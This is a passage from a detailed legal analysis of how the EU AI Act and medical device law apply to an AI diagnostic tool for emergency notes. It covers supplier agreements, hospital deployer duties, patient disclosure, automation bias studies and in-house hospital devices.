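Article 25(2) applies when one company replaces another as the provider of a system, as the reseller does when it retrains C's tool for children's hospitals. C must then give the reseller enough technical documentation to assess compliance, tell it about known failures, and provide targeted access for testing. If C knows that its tool misses more tears when a note is long, it must tell the reseller.

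C probably can't avoid the duty by forbidding such changes in its terms. The exception covers a provider that has clearly specified that its system is "not to be changed into a high-risk AI system", but C's tool is already high-risk. The exception fits the maker of the office chatbot that a hospital IT firm turned into a diagnostic aid, if the maker had clearly ruled out high-risk use.

Before the amendment, the exception ended by mentioning only the documentation, so the IT firm might have argued that the maker could keep its documents but still had to cooperate in other ways. The new wording prevents that argument. The amendment specifies more precisely what help a company owes, but also makes it easier for a company that has ruled out high-risk use to refuse.

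The exception still has a drafting flaw. Its opening words set aside the whole paragraph, including the rule that the original maker stops being the provider. On a literal reading, a chatbot maker that had ruled out high-risk use would remain a provider of the diagnostic aid, and so would be worse off for having given the warning. The closing words about cooperation and documentation suggest that legislators meant to remove only the duty to help.

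None of this reaches A, because Article 25(2) concerns providers of systems and A supplied only a model.

### Open weights with nobody to sign

Suppose C downloaded A's weights under a free licence and has had no contact with A. Article 53(2) releases A from documenting the model for C. Article 25(4) still requires an agreement, because its open-source exemption does not cover general-purpose models. But A may not reply when C writes, or may have gone out of business.

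One possible solution is to treat the licence as the agreement. The Act requires a written agreement but doesn't say that the parties must negotiate or sign it individually, and C accepts the licence by using the model. However, the agreement has to specify information and assistance, and a typical open-source licence provides the software "as is" with no promise of help. A could solve this by attaching a standard document to the licence that lists what A will disclose and whom to contact.

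Schnurr would solve this by limiting responsibilities under Article 25(4) to suppliers that have a direct contract with C concerning the high-risk system. A cannot make an agreement with a company it has never heard of. The same rule would protect a web service that an AI agent happens to call while running.

But legislators deliberately kept free general-purpose models within Article 25(4), and people usually obtain them without a contract about a particular product. Under Schnurr's rule, the duty would rarely apply to those models. His paper also belongs to a CERRE series that had support or input from members including Microsoft, which sells access to other companies' models. CERRE states that its members bear no responsibility for the contents.

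C could get the same weights from a cloud company that hosts them and is willing to sign a contract. The contract could cover logs, security and version control, but the host may know no more about A's training data than C does. Schnurr suggests that information should pass along the chain, with the host asking A and forwarding the answer to C. Article 25(4) doesn't cover what A owes the host, so this works only if the contract between A and the host provides for it.

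If no one will sign an agreement, C should keep a record of its requests, file what A has published and test the tool more heavily. This may not satisfy the letter of Article 25(4), but it would give the notified body some evidence about the tool, which an agreement with little in it would not.

Web search tools raise a similar problem. If C's product looked up treatment guidelines through a search engine during each consultation, the search company would be supplying a service used in a high-risk system. Schnurr points out that such services are often free to use but rarely open source, so the exemption doesn't help. C could avoid the issue by storing a checked copy of the guidelines.

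### Whether an adapter is a component or a model

B must make an agreement with C whether its adapter counts as a component or an AI model, because Article 25(4) now lists both and B charges for its work. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) treats fine-tuners as a separate group of actors, alongside model providers, integrators and deployers. The Act has no such category, which matters most when someone gives an adapter away.

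A university that publishes a free adapter for emergency notes under an open-source licence is exempt from Article 25(4) if the adapter is a component. If the adapter is an AI model, the university's position is less clear, because the exemption lists tools, services, processes and components but not models.

The exemption probably still applies. It covers components "other than general-purpose AI models", an exception that would be unnecessary if components did not include models. Recital 103 also counts models among open-source AI components. And an adapter that does nothing without A's weights is hard to describe as a general-purpose model in its own right.

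The result could change if the university added the adapter's correction UV to A's matrix W and released the combined weights as one large file. The file would give the same answers as the base model and adapter together, apart from small rounding differences. But the exemption does not cover general-purpose models, and the university would be distributing one, even though its training used far too little compute to make it the provider of a new one. C would then need an agreement with the university that it wouldn't need if the university released only the adapter.

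That difference seems arbitrary, and the promised guidelines could remove it. In the meantime, C should ask for the adapter as a separate file, which also makes it easier to test what the adapter changes.

### Trade secrets

A may regard its data sources as a trade secret, and B may not want C to know which hospitals supplied its notes. Article 25(5) protects intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, but only in relation to paragraphs 2 and 3. It omits paragraph 4, which deals with disclosure, but includes paragraph 3, which covers manufacturers that build AI into their products and requires no disclosure. This looks like a numbering mistake, and the legislators did not correct it when they amended the article.

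The gap matters less than it might seem. Recital 88, which Schnurr cites, says that suppliers should help without compromising their own intellectual property or trade secrets. Article 53(1)(b) has a similar reservation for model documentation. General trade secret law also still applies.

None of these provisions gives a supplier an automatic right to refuse. A can tell C that its model handles Polish abbreviations badly without revealing any code. B can disclose its list of hospitals under a confidentiality agreement, or describe them by size, country and type of department. C needs to know whether the notes from those hospitals resemble Hospital D's, and the hospitals' names may not help much with that.

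Schnurr suggests having an independent expert examine the most sensitive material and report the conclusions to C. The companies can arrange this by contract. He also suggests letting suppliers send information to an authority instead of to C, but acknowledges that this would change whom they owe the duty to. It would also leave C unable to use the information in its own risk management.

If A and C can't agree, the loss falls mainly on C, which still has to prove that its tool meets the requirements.

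### Supplier terms on medical use

C has to check that A's terms of use allow the product before it asks for any documents. Such terms can ban medical applications, permit them on conditions such as review by a clinician, or not mention them.

Schnurr thinks suppliers should be able to opt out of Article 25(4) by ruling out high-risk uses in their terms. He would make an exception where a supplier has a contract concerning the high-risk system and its conduct shows that it knew of and accepted the use, for example by marketing its model for that purpose. Without this exception, a supplier could sell to device makers and avoid its duties just by adding a ban to its terms.

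The text gives this opt-out little support. Paragraph 2 has an express exception for a company that rules out high-risk use, but paragraph 4 does not. Legislators amended both paragraphs in July 2026 and extended the exception in paragraph 2 without adding a similar one to paragraph 4, so it is hard to argue that the omission was an oversight.

The practical result for C is much the same either way. If A bans medical use and C goes ahead anyway, C breaches its contract and A may cut off its access. Notified bodies are unlikely to be comfortable with a device that depends on a supplier entitled to switch it off. Article 25(4) sets out what the companies must agree on once a model is part of a high-risk system, but it doesn't require A to license the model for that use.

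C should check the terms for conditions as carefully as for bans. If A requires a clinician to review every output, C has to build that step into the tool and include it in D's instructions. If the terms don't mention medicine, C should still ask for written permission that names the product and its intended purpose. Suppliers can change their online terms, so the permission should last for as long as C expects to sell the version it has had assessed.

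### A small buyer and a large laboratory

C may be one of many thousands of customers, and A can offer it a standard contract or nothing. Article 25(4) helps C by making the agreement a legal duty for both sides. According to Schnurr, the companies can decide how to cooperate but can't waive the duty. However, Article 25(4) sets no deadline, default terms or procedure for settling disagreements. If A sends a link to its public documentation and calls that the agreement, C will have to decide whether to accept it. Even if A were fined, C would still not have the missing test results.

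C has the most influence before it chooses a model. It can send the same questions to several suppliers and treat a refusal as a reason to go elsewhere. Device makers could also agree on a common set of questions, so that A has to answer them only once. Schnurr warns that too many broad requests could delay the legitimate ones, and that suppliers may stop serving high-risk customers if the duty seems open-ended. Losing those suppliers would hurt small medical companies more than most, because they are the least able to train a model themselves.

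Official contract terms would help with this. Article 25(4) allows, but doesn't require, the AI Office to write and recommend voluntary model contract terms, which it must publish free of charge. In June 2026, Schnurr still described them as something the AI Office might develop. The Commission's list of planned guidance for 2026, *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, includes the value-chain guidelines but not the model contract terms. The sentence in Article 25(4) about these terms also still omits AI models from the things a supplier might provide. This shouldn't prevent the AI Office from covering AI models, since the terms are voluntary and AI models probably count as components.

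The available templates only partly fit C's situation. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) are for public bodies that buy AI. A public hospital could use them with C, but they were not written for C's contracts with A and B. They are also a working document, not the Commission's official position. SCL's *EU AI Act Contractual Clauses* (2024), private model clauses from a society for technology lawyers, include a clause on third-party suppliers to providers. The SCL clauses predate the amendment, so C would have to check them against the new text.

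C could also request what Article 25(2) lists: technical documentation, known failure modes and access for testing. That list doesn't bind A or B, but it is the Act's own description of what a company needs to take responsibility for a system someone else built. A supplier would therefore struggle to argue that such requests are unreasonable in an agreement under Article 25(4).

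## What hospitals and other deployers must do

Company C, not Hospital D, must run the AI Act's risk management process and show that the tool's training data were representative, because Article 16(a) makes the provider responsible for the requirements in Articles 8 to 15. Article 26, which lists the duties of deployers, also contains the words "sufficiently representative", but there they describe input data, which is what the hospital feeds into the tool in daily use.

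### What Article 26 requires

The 2026 amendment left the deployer duties as they were. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the deployer of any high-risk system must:

- take measures to ensure that staff follow the provider's instructions
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- ensure that input data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose, as far as it controls them
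- monitor the system on the basis of the instructions, and report risks and serious incidents
- keep the logs under its control for at least six months
- inform workers and their representatives before using the system in the workplace
- cooperate with the authorities

The tool reads one note at a time, and a single note can't be representative of anything, so the duty on input data makes more sense when applied to the flow of notes. D decides which patients' notes reach the tool and which template the nurses fill in. If D adopted a shorter template without the second blood pressure reading, the tool would lose one of the signs of a torn aorta, and D would be responsible. C would be responsible if its software cut the reading off.

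It is unclear whether the duty to inform staff covers doctors who use a clinical AI tool. Article 26(7) covers workers who will be "subject to the use" of the system, which fits software that rates employees better than a tool that doctors use on patients. The European Commission's non-binding summary is broader and has employers notify affected workers whenever they use a high-risk system in the workplace. The narrow reading is closer to the article, but the tool's logs may also show which doctors override its suggestions, which could make the doctors subject to its use too. Telling them about the tool would take the deployer little effort.

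D must keep the logs for at least six months, and for a period that suits the tool's purpose. A family may complain about a missed tear a year later, so D would be wise to keep the logs for longer than six months if data protection law allows it.

For a diagnostic device, these duties start on 2 August 2028. If C's tool is already on the market by then, they apply only once C significantly changes its design. Under the European Union's 2026 amendment, however, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes. The amendment doesn't settle whether a public hospital counts as a public authority, so a publicly run D should plan for the 2030 deadline.

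C's duties may shrink before then, but D's probably won't, because the Commission's power to limit duties that device law already covers does not extend to Article 26. The amendment requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 26, which the original Act did not. During the consultation on the classification guidelines, Hogan Lovells noted that guidance on deployers' obligations would follow.

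### The hospital is the deployer and the doctor is a user

A doctor who reads C's suggestions is a user under the MDR, but D is the deployer under the AI Act. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that the difference is one of authority. The deployer takes responsibility for the decision to deploy a system and for how people use it, even if the deployer has no technical control. Employees who follow the deployer's instructions are not separate deployers, and an organisation remains the deployer when contractors operate the system for it. D is therefore still the deployer when the doctor is a locum.

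These guidelines cover Article 50, the Act's disclosure rules, but the Act defines a deployer the same way throughout. They are final but not binding. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) postponed formal adoption until translations were ready, and the Commission's publication page, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), now describes them as adopted.

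Outsourcing can make the contractor the deployer. The European Commission does not treat a company as a deployer if it commissions an advertisement and leaves the agency to decide whether and how to use AI. By the same reasoning, if D sends its scans to an outside radiology firm and leaves that choice to the firm, the firm is the deployer.

It is harder to say who the deployer is when a doctor pastes a patient's note into a chatbot on her own phone. Her hospital has not decided to deploy the chatbot and may have forbidden it, so she is hardly acting on the hospital's instructions. She is also using it professionally, so she may be the deployer herself. She would have few duties under the AI Act unless the chatbot is high-risk, though she may well have broken data protection law.

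D also has an AI literacy duty, which already applies and covers all its AI systems. Article 4 originally required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as far as possible, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Since July 2026, they need only take measures to support the development of that literacy, and they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. EU legislators thought the stricter duty was unsuitable for some organisations and a burden on smaller ones in particular.

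The softer wording helps D with a billing clerk who uses a chatbot to draft letters. It helps D less with the doctors who oversee C's tool, because Article 26(2) will require those doctors to have the necessary competence and training.

### Extra duties for Annex III systems

Some deployer duties apply only to systems with a use listed in Annex III, so D does not have those duties for most diagnostic devices. The table compares C's tool as sold with a version that also labels each patient's urgency red, amber or green, which would make it an emergency triage system.

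| D's duty | Tool as sold | Tool with urgency label |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, oversight, input data, monitoring and logs (Article 26) | From August 2028 | From December 2027, on a literal reading |
| Tell patients that D is using the system on them (Article 26(11)) | No | Yes |
| Assess the impact on fundamental rights before first use (Article 27) | No | Yes, if D is a public body or provides public services |
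| Explain a decision to a patient who asks (Article 86) | No | Yes, if it significantly affects the patient |
| Register its use in the EU database (Article 26(8)) | No | Yes, if D is a public authority |

C could therefore give D several new duties by adding a coloured label in a software update. D's contract should require C to announce such a change early enough for D to prepare.

The rule in the last row has a drafting problem. Article 26(8) forbids public authorities from using a high-risk system that is missing from the AI Act's database, but providers have to register only Annex III systems there. Read literally, the rule means a public hospital could never use an AI system that is high-risk only as a medical device. The ban must be meant only for systems that have to be registered.

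#### The fundamental rights impact assessment

The European Commission's *Article 27* page says the fundamental rights impact assessment applies to systems that are high-risk under Article 6(2), which covers the uses listed in Annex III. Public bodies must carry it out, as must private bodies that provide public services, and the Commission's *Recital 96* page gives healthcare as an example of such a service. A private hospital that treats publicly insured patients should therefore expect to be covered.

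The assessment has six parts, set out in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, a copy of the amended text. D would describe:

- the process in which it will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to them
- its arrangements for human oversight
- what it will do if those risks materialise, including how people can complain

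For a triage tool, a specific risk might be that it assigns a lower urgency to patients who speak through an interpreter because their notes are shorter. D must send the results to the market surveillance authority and update the assessment when circumstances change. In similar cases, D can rely on an earlier assessment, including one by C. The amendment also lets D refer to its data protection impact assessment or copy parts of it.

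*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that Article 27 sets only a minimum, and that national authorities may scrutinise deployments more strictly. It contrasts Article 27 with the provider duties, which the Act harmonises fully. If the paper is right, a member state might be able to require assessments of diagnostic devices too.

#### The right to an explanation

A patient who waited four hours because the triage tool marked her green could ask D for an explanation under Article 86. D would have to explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements, according to the European Commission's *Article 86* page. But a patient who may have suffered far more has no such right if he was sent home because C's tool, as sold, left a torn aorta off its list.

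The legislators postponed the high-risk rules in Chapter III, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it formally took effect in August 2026. It probably has no practical effect yet, because the rule that makes Annex III systems high-risk does not apply until December 2027.

One rationale for treating the two patients differently is that the Annex III duties largely concern fair treatment, such as who gets a benefit or which patient a hospital sees first, while device law concerns product safety. This is a weak reason for leaving the second patient uninformed, unless another law requires that he be told AI was involved.

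### What patients learn under other rules

Article 50, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires providers to design interactive AI systems so that people know they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's guidelines limit this to people who interact with the system directly. That excludes a patient, such as the one with the missed tear, who hears a diagnosis from a doctor who used the tool. The doctor does interact with it, but the guidelines consider the use of AI obvious in diagnostic systems meant only for properly trained health professionals. Article 50 therefore doesn't require C to notify the doctor or the patient.

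The provider of a symptom chatbot on D's website can't rely on the AI being obvious, because the users include children and elderly people. One clear notice before the first exchange is usually enough, but the European Commission considers reminders likely to be necessary for riskier uses such as health advice. If the chatbot only drafts replies, and a nurse properly reviews and sends them, Article 50(1) requires no notice. The mere possibility of a nurse intervening does not remove the duty.

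Article 50 requires deployers of biometric categorisation systems, including hospitals, to inform the people exposed to them, whether or not the system is high-risk. Some hospitals may not realise this duty applies to them. To define biometric categorisation, the guidelines refer to the Commission's classification guidelines, whose draft counts gait and heart recordings as biometric data. On that reading, a clinic that uses AI to sort patients into disease stages by how they walk has had to inform those patients since August 2026.

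The same could be true of software that sorts patients by their ECGs. Legislators probably didn't want a special notice for every ECG that AI reads, and the final classification guidelines may narrow the draft. Until they are published, a sign in the ECG room is a cheap precaution. The European Commission accepts a similar notice at the entrance to an exhibition that sorts visitors by age.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, fills part of the gap. D must tell patients why it processes their data and who receives the data. If a decision rests solely on automated processing and significantly affects a patient, the patient can also ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that this right takes precedence and that Article 86 of the AI Act applies only where the GDPR gives no right to an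 explanation.

A doctor makes the final decision with C's tool, so the GDPR's rules on automated decisions normally don't apply. But in its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice treated a credit score as an automated decision where the lender relied heavily on it. If D's doctors nearly always follow the tool's list, a patient could argue that the list is an automated decision too.

National medical law may require more disclosure to patients. Since 2021, France's Public Health Code has required health professionals who use a medical device based on machine learning to make sure the patient knows. A patient in France would therefore learn about C's tool. Elsewhere, this would depend on national rules about informed consent and medical records.

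### When D's patients are older than C's test patients

Suppose C tested its tool on 400 patients with a torn aorta, and only 20 of them were over 80. A third of the patients in D's emergency department are over 80. C's instructions cover all adults and give the share of tears the tool lists as 90%, with no separate figure for patients over 80.

D should first check the instructions. If they excluded patients over 80, D would have to keep those patients' notes out of the tool, and a policy of using it for them anyway could make D a provider. Here the instructions include all adults, so D may use the tool. But D knows something about its patients that C may not, so it should ask C for the missing figure. C replies that the tool listed 16 of the 20 tears. That is 80% (95% interval 58% to 92%), so the tool may be much worse for these patients or about as good as for everyone else.

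D can leave that question to C, because D sees far too few tears to answer it. D also has no duty to retrain the tool or find more test data for C.

D must monitor the tool, and it can learn something from more common conditions. It could take 200 patients over 80 and 200 younger patients, all with a confirmed serious diagnosis, and count how often the tool listed that diagnosis. Suppose the tool listed it for 82% of the older patients and 91% of the younger ones. That 9-point gap has a margin of error of about 7 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The Act doesn't require this particular audit, but it would take a few days, and D should send C the result because C could not easily collect this evidence itself.

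Under Article 26(5), D must also stop using the tool if it has reason to consider that using it as instructed may result in a "risk" within the meaning of Article 79(1). That article takes its definition from the EU's general law on market surveillance, under which the danger must exceed what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's intended purpose. Mistakes alone don't show that the tool poses such a risk, but the duty to stop can apply before D has proof of one.

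The 9-point gap alone is a borderline case. D could reasonably warn its doctors and give C a short deadline to explain the gap. If the tool then left out two tears in patients over 80 within a month, even though staff had followed the instructions, D should suspend it. D would also have to inform C and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. If a patient died and the tool may have contributed, D would have to consider the separate duty to report serious incidents immediately, first to C and then to the authority.

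It is less clear whether D could stop using the tool only for patients over 80. Article 26(5) requires D to suspend "the use of that system", which most naturally means all use. But if the tool works well for younger patients, switching it off could harm them. D's best course would be to suspend it completely, then ask C and the authority to agree to restricted use. Meanwhile, D's doctors must be able to work without the tool.

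### How well doctors catch the tool's mistakes

Article 26(2) specifies what overseers need, but not how many of the tool's errors they must catch. D could meet every requirement and still have doctors who accept wrong suggestions, a tendency called automation bias. A randomised trial from 2025 tested for it in doctors using a language model.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* recruited physicians from several medical institutions in Pakistan between June and August 2025. According to NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). One group received error-free suggestions, while the other received suggestions to which the researchers had added clinically significant errors. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted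 the model.

Patel reports in a newsletter on healthcare innovation that errors appeared in three of the six cases. Physicians who received the errors scored 73.3% on diagnostic accuracy, compared with 84.9% for those who did not. This is a raw gap of 11.6 percentage points; Patel's figure of 14 is probably adjusted for differences between participants. Accuracy on the most likely diagnosis was 18.3 points lower among physicians who received the errors. If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases where they appeared, the raw loss in those cases was about 23 points.

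Both groups in the trial had access to AI, although Patel describes the result as a reduction "from AI exposure". The trial compared bad advice with good advice, so it can't show whether doctors do worse with AI than without it. An error in half the cases is also far more than D should expect from a tool that has passed a conformity assessment. The effect in a real department could be smaller or larger, because doctors might grow more suspicious if errors are frequent but be caught off guard if they are rare.

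A second worry is that doctors lose skills they no longer practise. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after they introduced AI to detect polyps. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these colonoscopies before the introduction (226 of 795) and 22.4% after it (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

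The doctors were experienced, so beginners' mistakes don't explain the fall. But the study was observational, and other things changed between the two periods. The centres did many more colonoscopies after introducing the AI, for example, and haste or tiredness could account for part of the drop. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill, and the doctors may have paid less attention when the AI was off. Inattention would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill, but it would be just as bad for the patients examined without the AI.

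Neither study shows that hospitals should avoid such tools. Suppose C's tool omits 10% of tears and a doctor working alone misses 20%. If the doctor acts on every tear the tool lists, patients are in danger only when both miss it:

share missed by both = share the tool omits × share of those the doctor also misses

If her errors are independent of the tool's, together they miss 10% × 20%, or 2%, of tears. If the lack of a flag reassures her so much that she misses 60% of the tears the tool misses, the share rises to 6%, which is still far below the 20% she would miss alone. These figures are invented, but they show that automation bias can do real harm even when a tool helps patients overall. D should therefore try to protect the doctor's independent judgement.

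**Interface design.** C could make the tool ask for the doctor's own diagnoses first, but this takes time, and busy doctors may type anything to get past the screen. D can organise oversight as it chooses but can't redesign the software, so it should look for such features before buying.

**Training.** The physicians in the Pakistani trial had 20 hours of training, and wrong advice still misled them. The course may have helped somewhat, since the trial had no untrained group for comparison. Patel concludes that the problem is neurobiological rather than educational, but the trial tested neither explanation. Teaching doctors where this tool fails, for example on long notes, might work better than a general course, though the trial did not test that either.

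A second doctor could check only the notes that mention a warning sign of a tear when the tool has not listed one. If D sees 5,000 patients with chest pain a year and 4% of their notes meet that rule, she would review 200 notes a year, or about four a week. She should read each note before seeing the tool's list. The rule would miss any warning sign that nobody thought to include or that the nurse didn't write down.

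D must also give its reviewers real power. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that an organisational chart does not prove oversight. It recommends recording who the reviewer is, what she may decide, what should make her intervene and whom she should alert. D could, for example, name a senior emergency doctor who can switch the tool off at night without first calling the IT department.

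Preserving skills may be harder, because having doctors work without the tool on some days may not be enough. The Polish centres were already doing something similar. After they introduced AI, the date of each examination determined whether the doctor used it, and detection without AI still declined. D should therefore measure how its doctors perform without the tool, starting before it goes live.

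## Hospitals that build or fine-tune their own tools

Suppose Hospital D builds its own tool instead of buying C's. Its IT department downloads A's open weights, trains an adapter on 20,000 of the hospital's own emergency notes and adds a screen that suggests diagnoses to doctors. D is a provider under the AI Act even though it sells nothing, because it has developed an AI system for its own use and put it into service under its own name.

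D takes on this role when its doctors first use the tool for its intended purpose, and it is also the deployer. It does not become a model provider, because 20,000 notes of about 1,000 tokens each total 20 million tokens. That is a fifth of what B used for its adapter, and B was already far below the threshold.

Because the tool informs diagnoses, it is a medical device of at least class IIa. A company selling it would need a notified body to assess it. D may not need one, because device law has an exemption for hospitals that make their own devices.

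### The in-house device rule

Article 5(5) of the MDR frees a health institution from most of the regulation for devices that it makes and uses itself. D doesn't have to apply for this. *Early and accelerated access programs for medical devices in the European Union* describes such EU-level provisions as legal exceptions rather than structured programmes. D therefore decides for itself whether it qualifies, though the national authority can ask for its reasons and inspect it. The main conditions are:

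- D does not transfer the device to another legal entity.
- D does not manufacture it on an industrial scale.
- D makes and uses it under an appropriate quality management system.
- D justifies in its documentation that no equivalent device on the market can meet the specific needs of the target patients, or meet them at the appropriate level of performance.
- D documents the design, manufacture, performance and intended purpose in enough detail for an authority to check them.
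- D publishes a declaration that identifies the device and explains any safety or performance requirement it does not fully meet.
- D reviews experience from clinical use and corrects problems.

The MDR's general safety and performance requirements still apply. For software, these include risk management, validation and IT security. D therefore has to test its tool, but no notified body checks the results. OpenRegulatory advises a hospital with its own decision software to work through the checklist of requirements and write the necessary procedures and statements.

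The IVDR has a similar rule for laboratory tests. It also requires the hospital's laboratory to comply with the standard EN ISO 15189 or with national rules. Its condition about equivalent products on the market does not apply until 31 December 2030, so until then a hospital that builds AI to read tissue samples has an easier route than one that builds AI to read emergency notes.

#### Transfers and industrial scale

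The ban on transfers covers many ordinary forms of cooperation. D's own doctors can use the tool remotely, but if D gives a login to a neighbouring clinic that is a separate legal entity, D makes the tool available outside the institution. The same applies to sharing between hospitals in one group if they are separate legal entities.

The MDR doesn't define "industrial scale" or set a numerical limit. The phrase is easier to apply to hip implants than to software, because D can run one copy of its tool on 100 notes a year or on 100,000. A tool that serves only D's own patients probably stays within the rule.

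#### Showing that no marketed device is good enough

C's tool is on the market and does much the same job, so D has to explain why it isn't good enough for D's patients. Saving on licence fees would be a weak reason, because the condition concerns patients' needs.

D could compare the two tools on 300 notes that it did not use for training, all from patients over 80 with a confirmed serious diagnosis. Suppose C's tool lists the diagnosis for 246 of them (82%) and D's for 270 (90%). Both tools read the same notes, so the margin of error depends on the cases where they disagree. If only D's tool is right in b cases and only C's in c cases, out of n, the 95% margin on the difference is roughly:

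1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

With b = 34 and c = 10, the difference is 8 percentage points, plus or minus 4. That is reasonable evidence that D's tool performs better for patients over 80. On a strict reading, it does not justify using D's tool on younger patients, for whom C's may be just as good.

In *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026) argue that software makers can satisfy this kind of condition too easily, because they can always add or alter a feature. They are criticising a proposal to relax the in-house rule, and one of them works for the device maker Philips, but their argument also applies to the current condition. An extra feature should count only if patients need it. Even so, a hospital that wants to build its own tool will usually find something the commercial product doesn't do.

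A tool with a narrow purpose is easier to justify because it competes with far fewer products than a general diagnostic aid for every adult in the emergency department. *Collaborative and Cooperative Hospital "In-House" Medical Device Development and Implementation* describes three AI systems developed in-house in a German hospital setting, each with its own intended purpose, clinical indication and target group.

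### Whether an in-house diagnostic tool is high-risk

Article 6(1) of the AI Act makes a medical device high-risk only if it must undergo third-party assessment. An in-house device that meets the conditions of Article 5(5) of the medical device regulations doesn't have to, and MDCG 2025-6 concludes that it is not high-risk. The in-house row in the document's table of device classes has no footnote, although one qualifies the row on products without a medical purpose.

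The text of the FAQ repeats the answer, but only for devices that meet the conditions of Article 5(5). It also says that other AI Act obligations, including the prohibitions, still apply. A note says that further guidance will follow on "appropriate requirements" for in-house AI because of its inherent possible risks, so the two groups that issued the FAQ evidently saw that their answer leaves a gap.

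The European Commission's draft classification guidelines give some support to the opposite view. Under the draft, the deciding factor is whether product law subjects the product to enhanced scrutiny, as it normally does for diagnostic software. A diagnostic tool that a hospital builds itself could therefore be high-risk even without a third-party check, just as a toy can remain high-risk when its maker skips that check.

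No authority appears to have adopted this argument, and the draft doesn't mention in-house devices. The comparison with toys is also weak, because a toy maker chooses between procedures that toy law provides, whereas Article 5(5) exempts in-house devices from the MDR's conformity assessment altogether. MDCG 2025-6 fits the wording of Article 6(1) better, although the result is hard to defend as policy, since leaving a torn aorta off the list is just as dangerous whether C or D built the tool.

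If D's tool is not high-risk, D doesn't have to meet Articles 9 to 15 or the deployer duties in Article 26, including those on oversight and logs, because these cover only high-risk systems. According to OpenRegulatory's explainer, the rules that can still apply are those on prohibited practices, transparency and AI literacy. D would be wise to keep logs anyway, since the MDR requires it to review its experience with the tool.

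D also loses the right to a written agreement with its suppliers, which Article 25(4) gives only to providers of high-risk systems, so D cannot use that article to ask A about known weaknesses. If A's open-source release is also exempt from the documentation duty, D may have little more to rely on than A's public summary and D's own tests.

All of this applies only while D meets the conditions. If it shares the tool with the neighbouring clinic, it loses the exemption and immediately needs a notified body under the MDR. The tool then also becomes high-risk under the AI Act, with duties from August 2028. D could also lose the exemption if C improves its product so much that D can no longer justify having its own.

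### In-house triage tools

The exemption helps much less if D's tool also triages emergency patients by labelling them red, amber or green. Annex III lists emergency triage as a high-risk use, so the tool is high-risk even though no notified body is involved.

The European Commission's draft covers hospitals that build their own tools, though it doesn't mention them. If Article 6(1) is "not applicable" to a triage tool, the tool is high-risk under Annex III instead.

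MDCG 2025-6 doesn't help D, even though it says in-house devices are not high-risk and makes no exception for triage. The only reason it gives is that no notified body is involved, which matters only for Article 6(1). It also says that the device route alone should prevail where both routes apply, but only Annex III applies to D's tool.

D would therefore have the full duties of a high-risk provider as well as those of a deployer. They start in December 2027, without the doubt about dates that affects C's version. D would carry out the conformity assessment itself under Annex VI of the AI Act, in three steps:

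1. It verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17.
2. It examines its technical documentation to see whether the tool meets the high-risk requirements.
3. It verifies that the design process and the monitoring after release match that documentation.

A list of diagnoses that omits a torn aorta can be as deadly as a wrong green label, but only the label makes D's in-house tool high-risk. D could avoid the high-risk duties by removing the label, provided that it doesn't use the list to decide whom to see first.

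### Three hospitals compared

One hospital buys C's tool and uses it as sold. A second buys it and changes the tool's prompts and the documents it searches. A third trains its own adapter, as D does above. The table covers the case where the third hospital meets the conditions of Article 5(5).

| | Buys C's tool | Changes prompts and sources | Trains its own adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role under the AI Act | Deployer | Deployer if C foresaw the changes, otherwise probably provider | Provider and deployer |
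| Who must test for missed tears | C | C if it foresaw the changes, otherwise the hospital | The hospital |
| Does a notified body check it? | Yes | Yes for C's version; a modified version may need a new check | No |
| High-risk as a diagnostic tool? | Yes | Yes, unless the in-house rule covers the modified tool | No |
| High-risk with an urgency label? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The middle hospital is the hardest to classify. Suppose it adds 300 of its own treatment protocols to the documents that C's tool searches. One old protocol advises against scanning patients under 40 with chest pain, and the tool stops listing a torn aorta as a possible diagnosis for those patients. The hospital has changed the tool's behaviour without changing the model's weights.

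As with a changed setting, the hospital remains a deployer if C foresaw and tested the addition of documents, but probably becomes the provider if the hospital's own IT staff bypassed a lock to add them. It could then also take on the manufacturer's obligations under the MDR, which apply to anyone who changes a device already on the market in a way that may affect its compliance.

A hospital that modifies C's tool may be able to avoid becoming its provider. Article 25(1)(b) makes the hospital a provider only if the modified system remains high-risk. According to *Collaborative and Cooperative Hospital "In-House" Medical Device Development and Implementation*, the in-house rule also covers combining or modifying existing systems. If it covers the modified tool, no notified body has to assess the tool, so it would no longer be high-risk as a device. The hospital could then have fewer AI Act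 duties after changing the tool than before.

Legislators probably didn't intend that. MDCG 2025-6 notes that, under Article 43(4), a substantially modified high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment even if the current deployer just keeps using it. The hospital would also have to show that C's original product, which is still on sale, doesn't meet its patients' needs, and it will struggle to do so if it bypassed the lock and only later looked for an exemption. It would be safer to ask C to test the added documents and include them in its own assessment.

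### Whether the law favours building over buying

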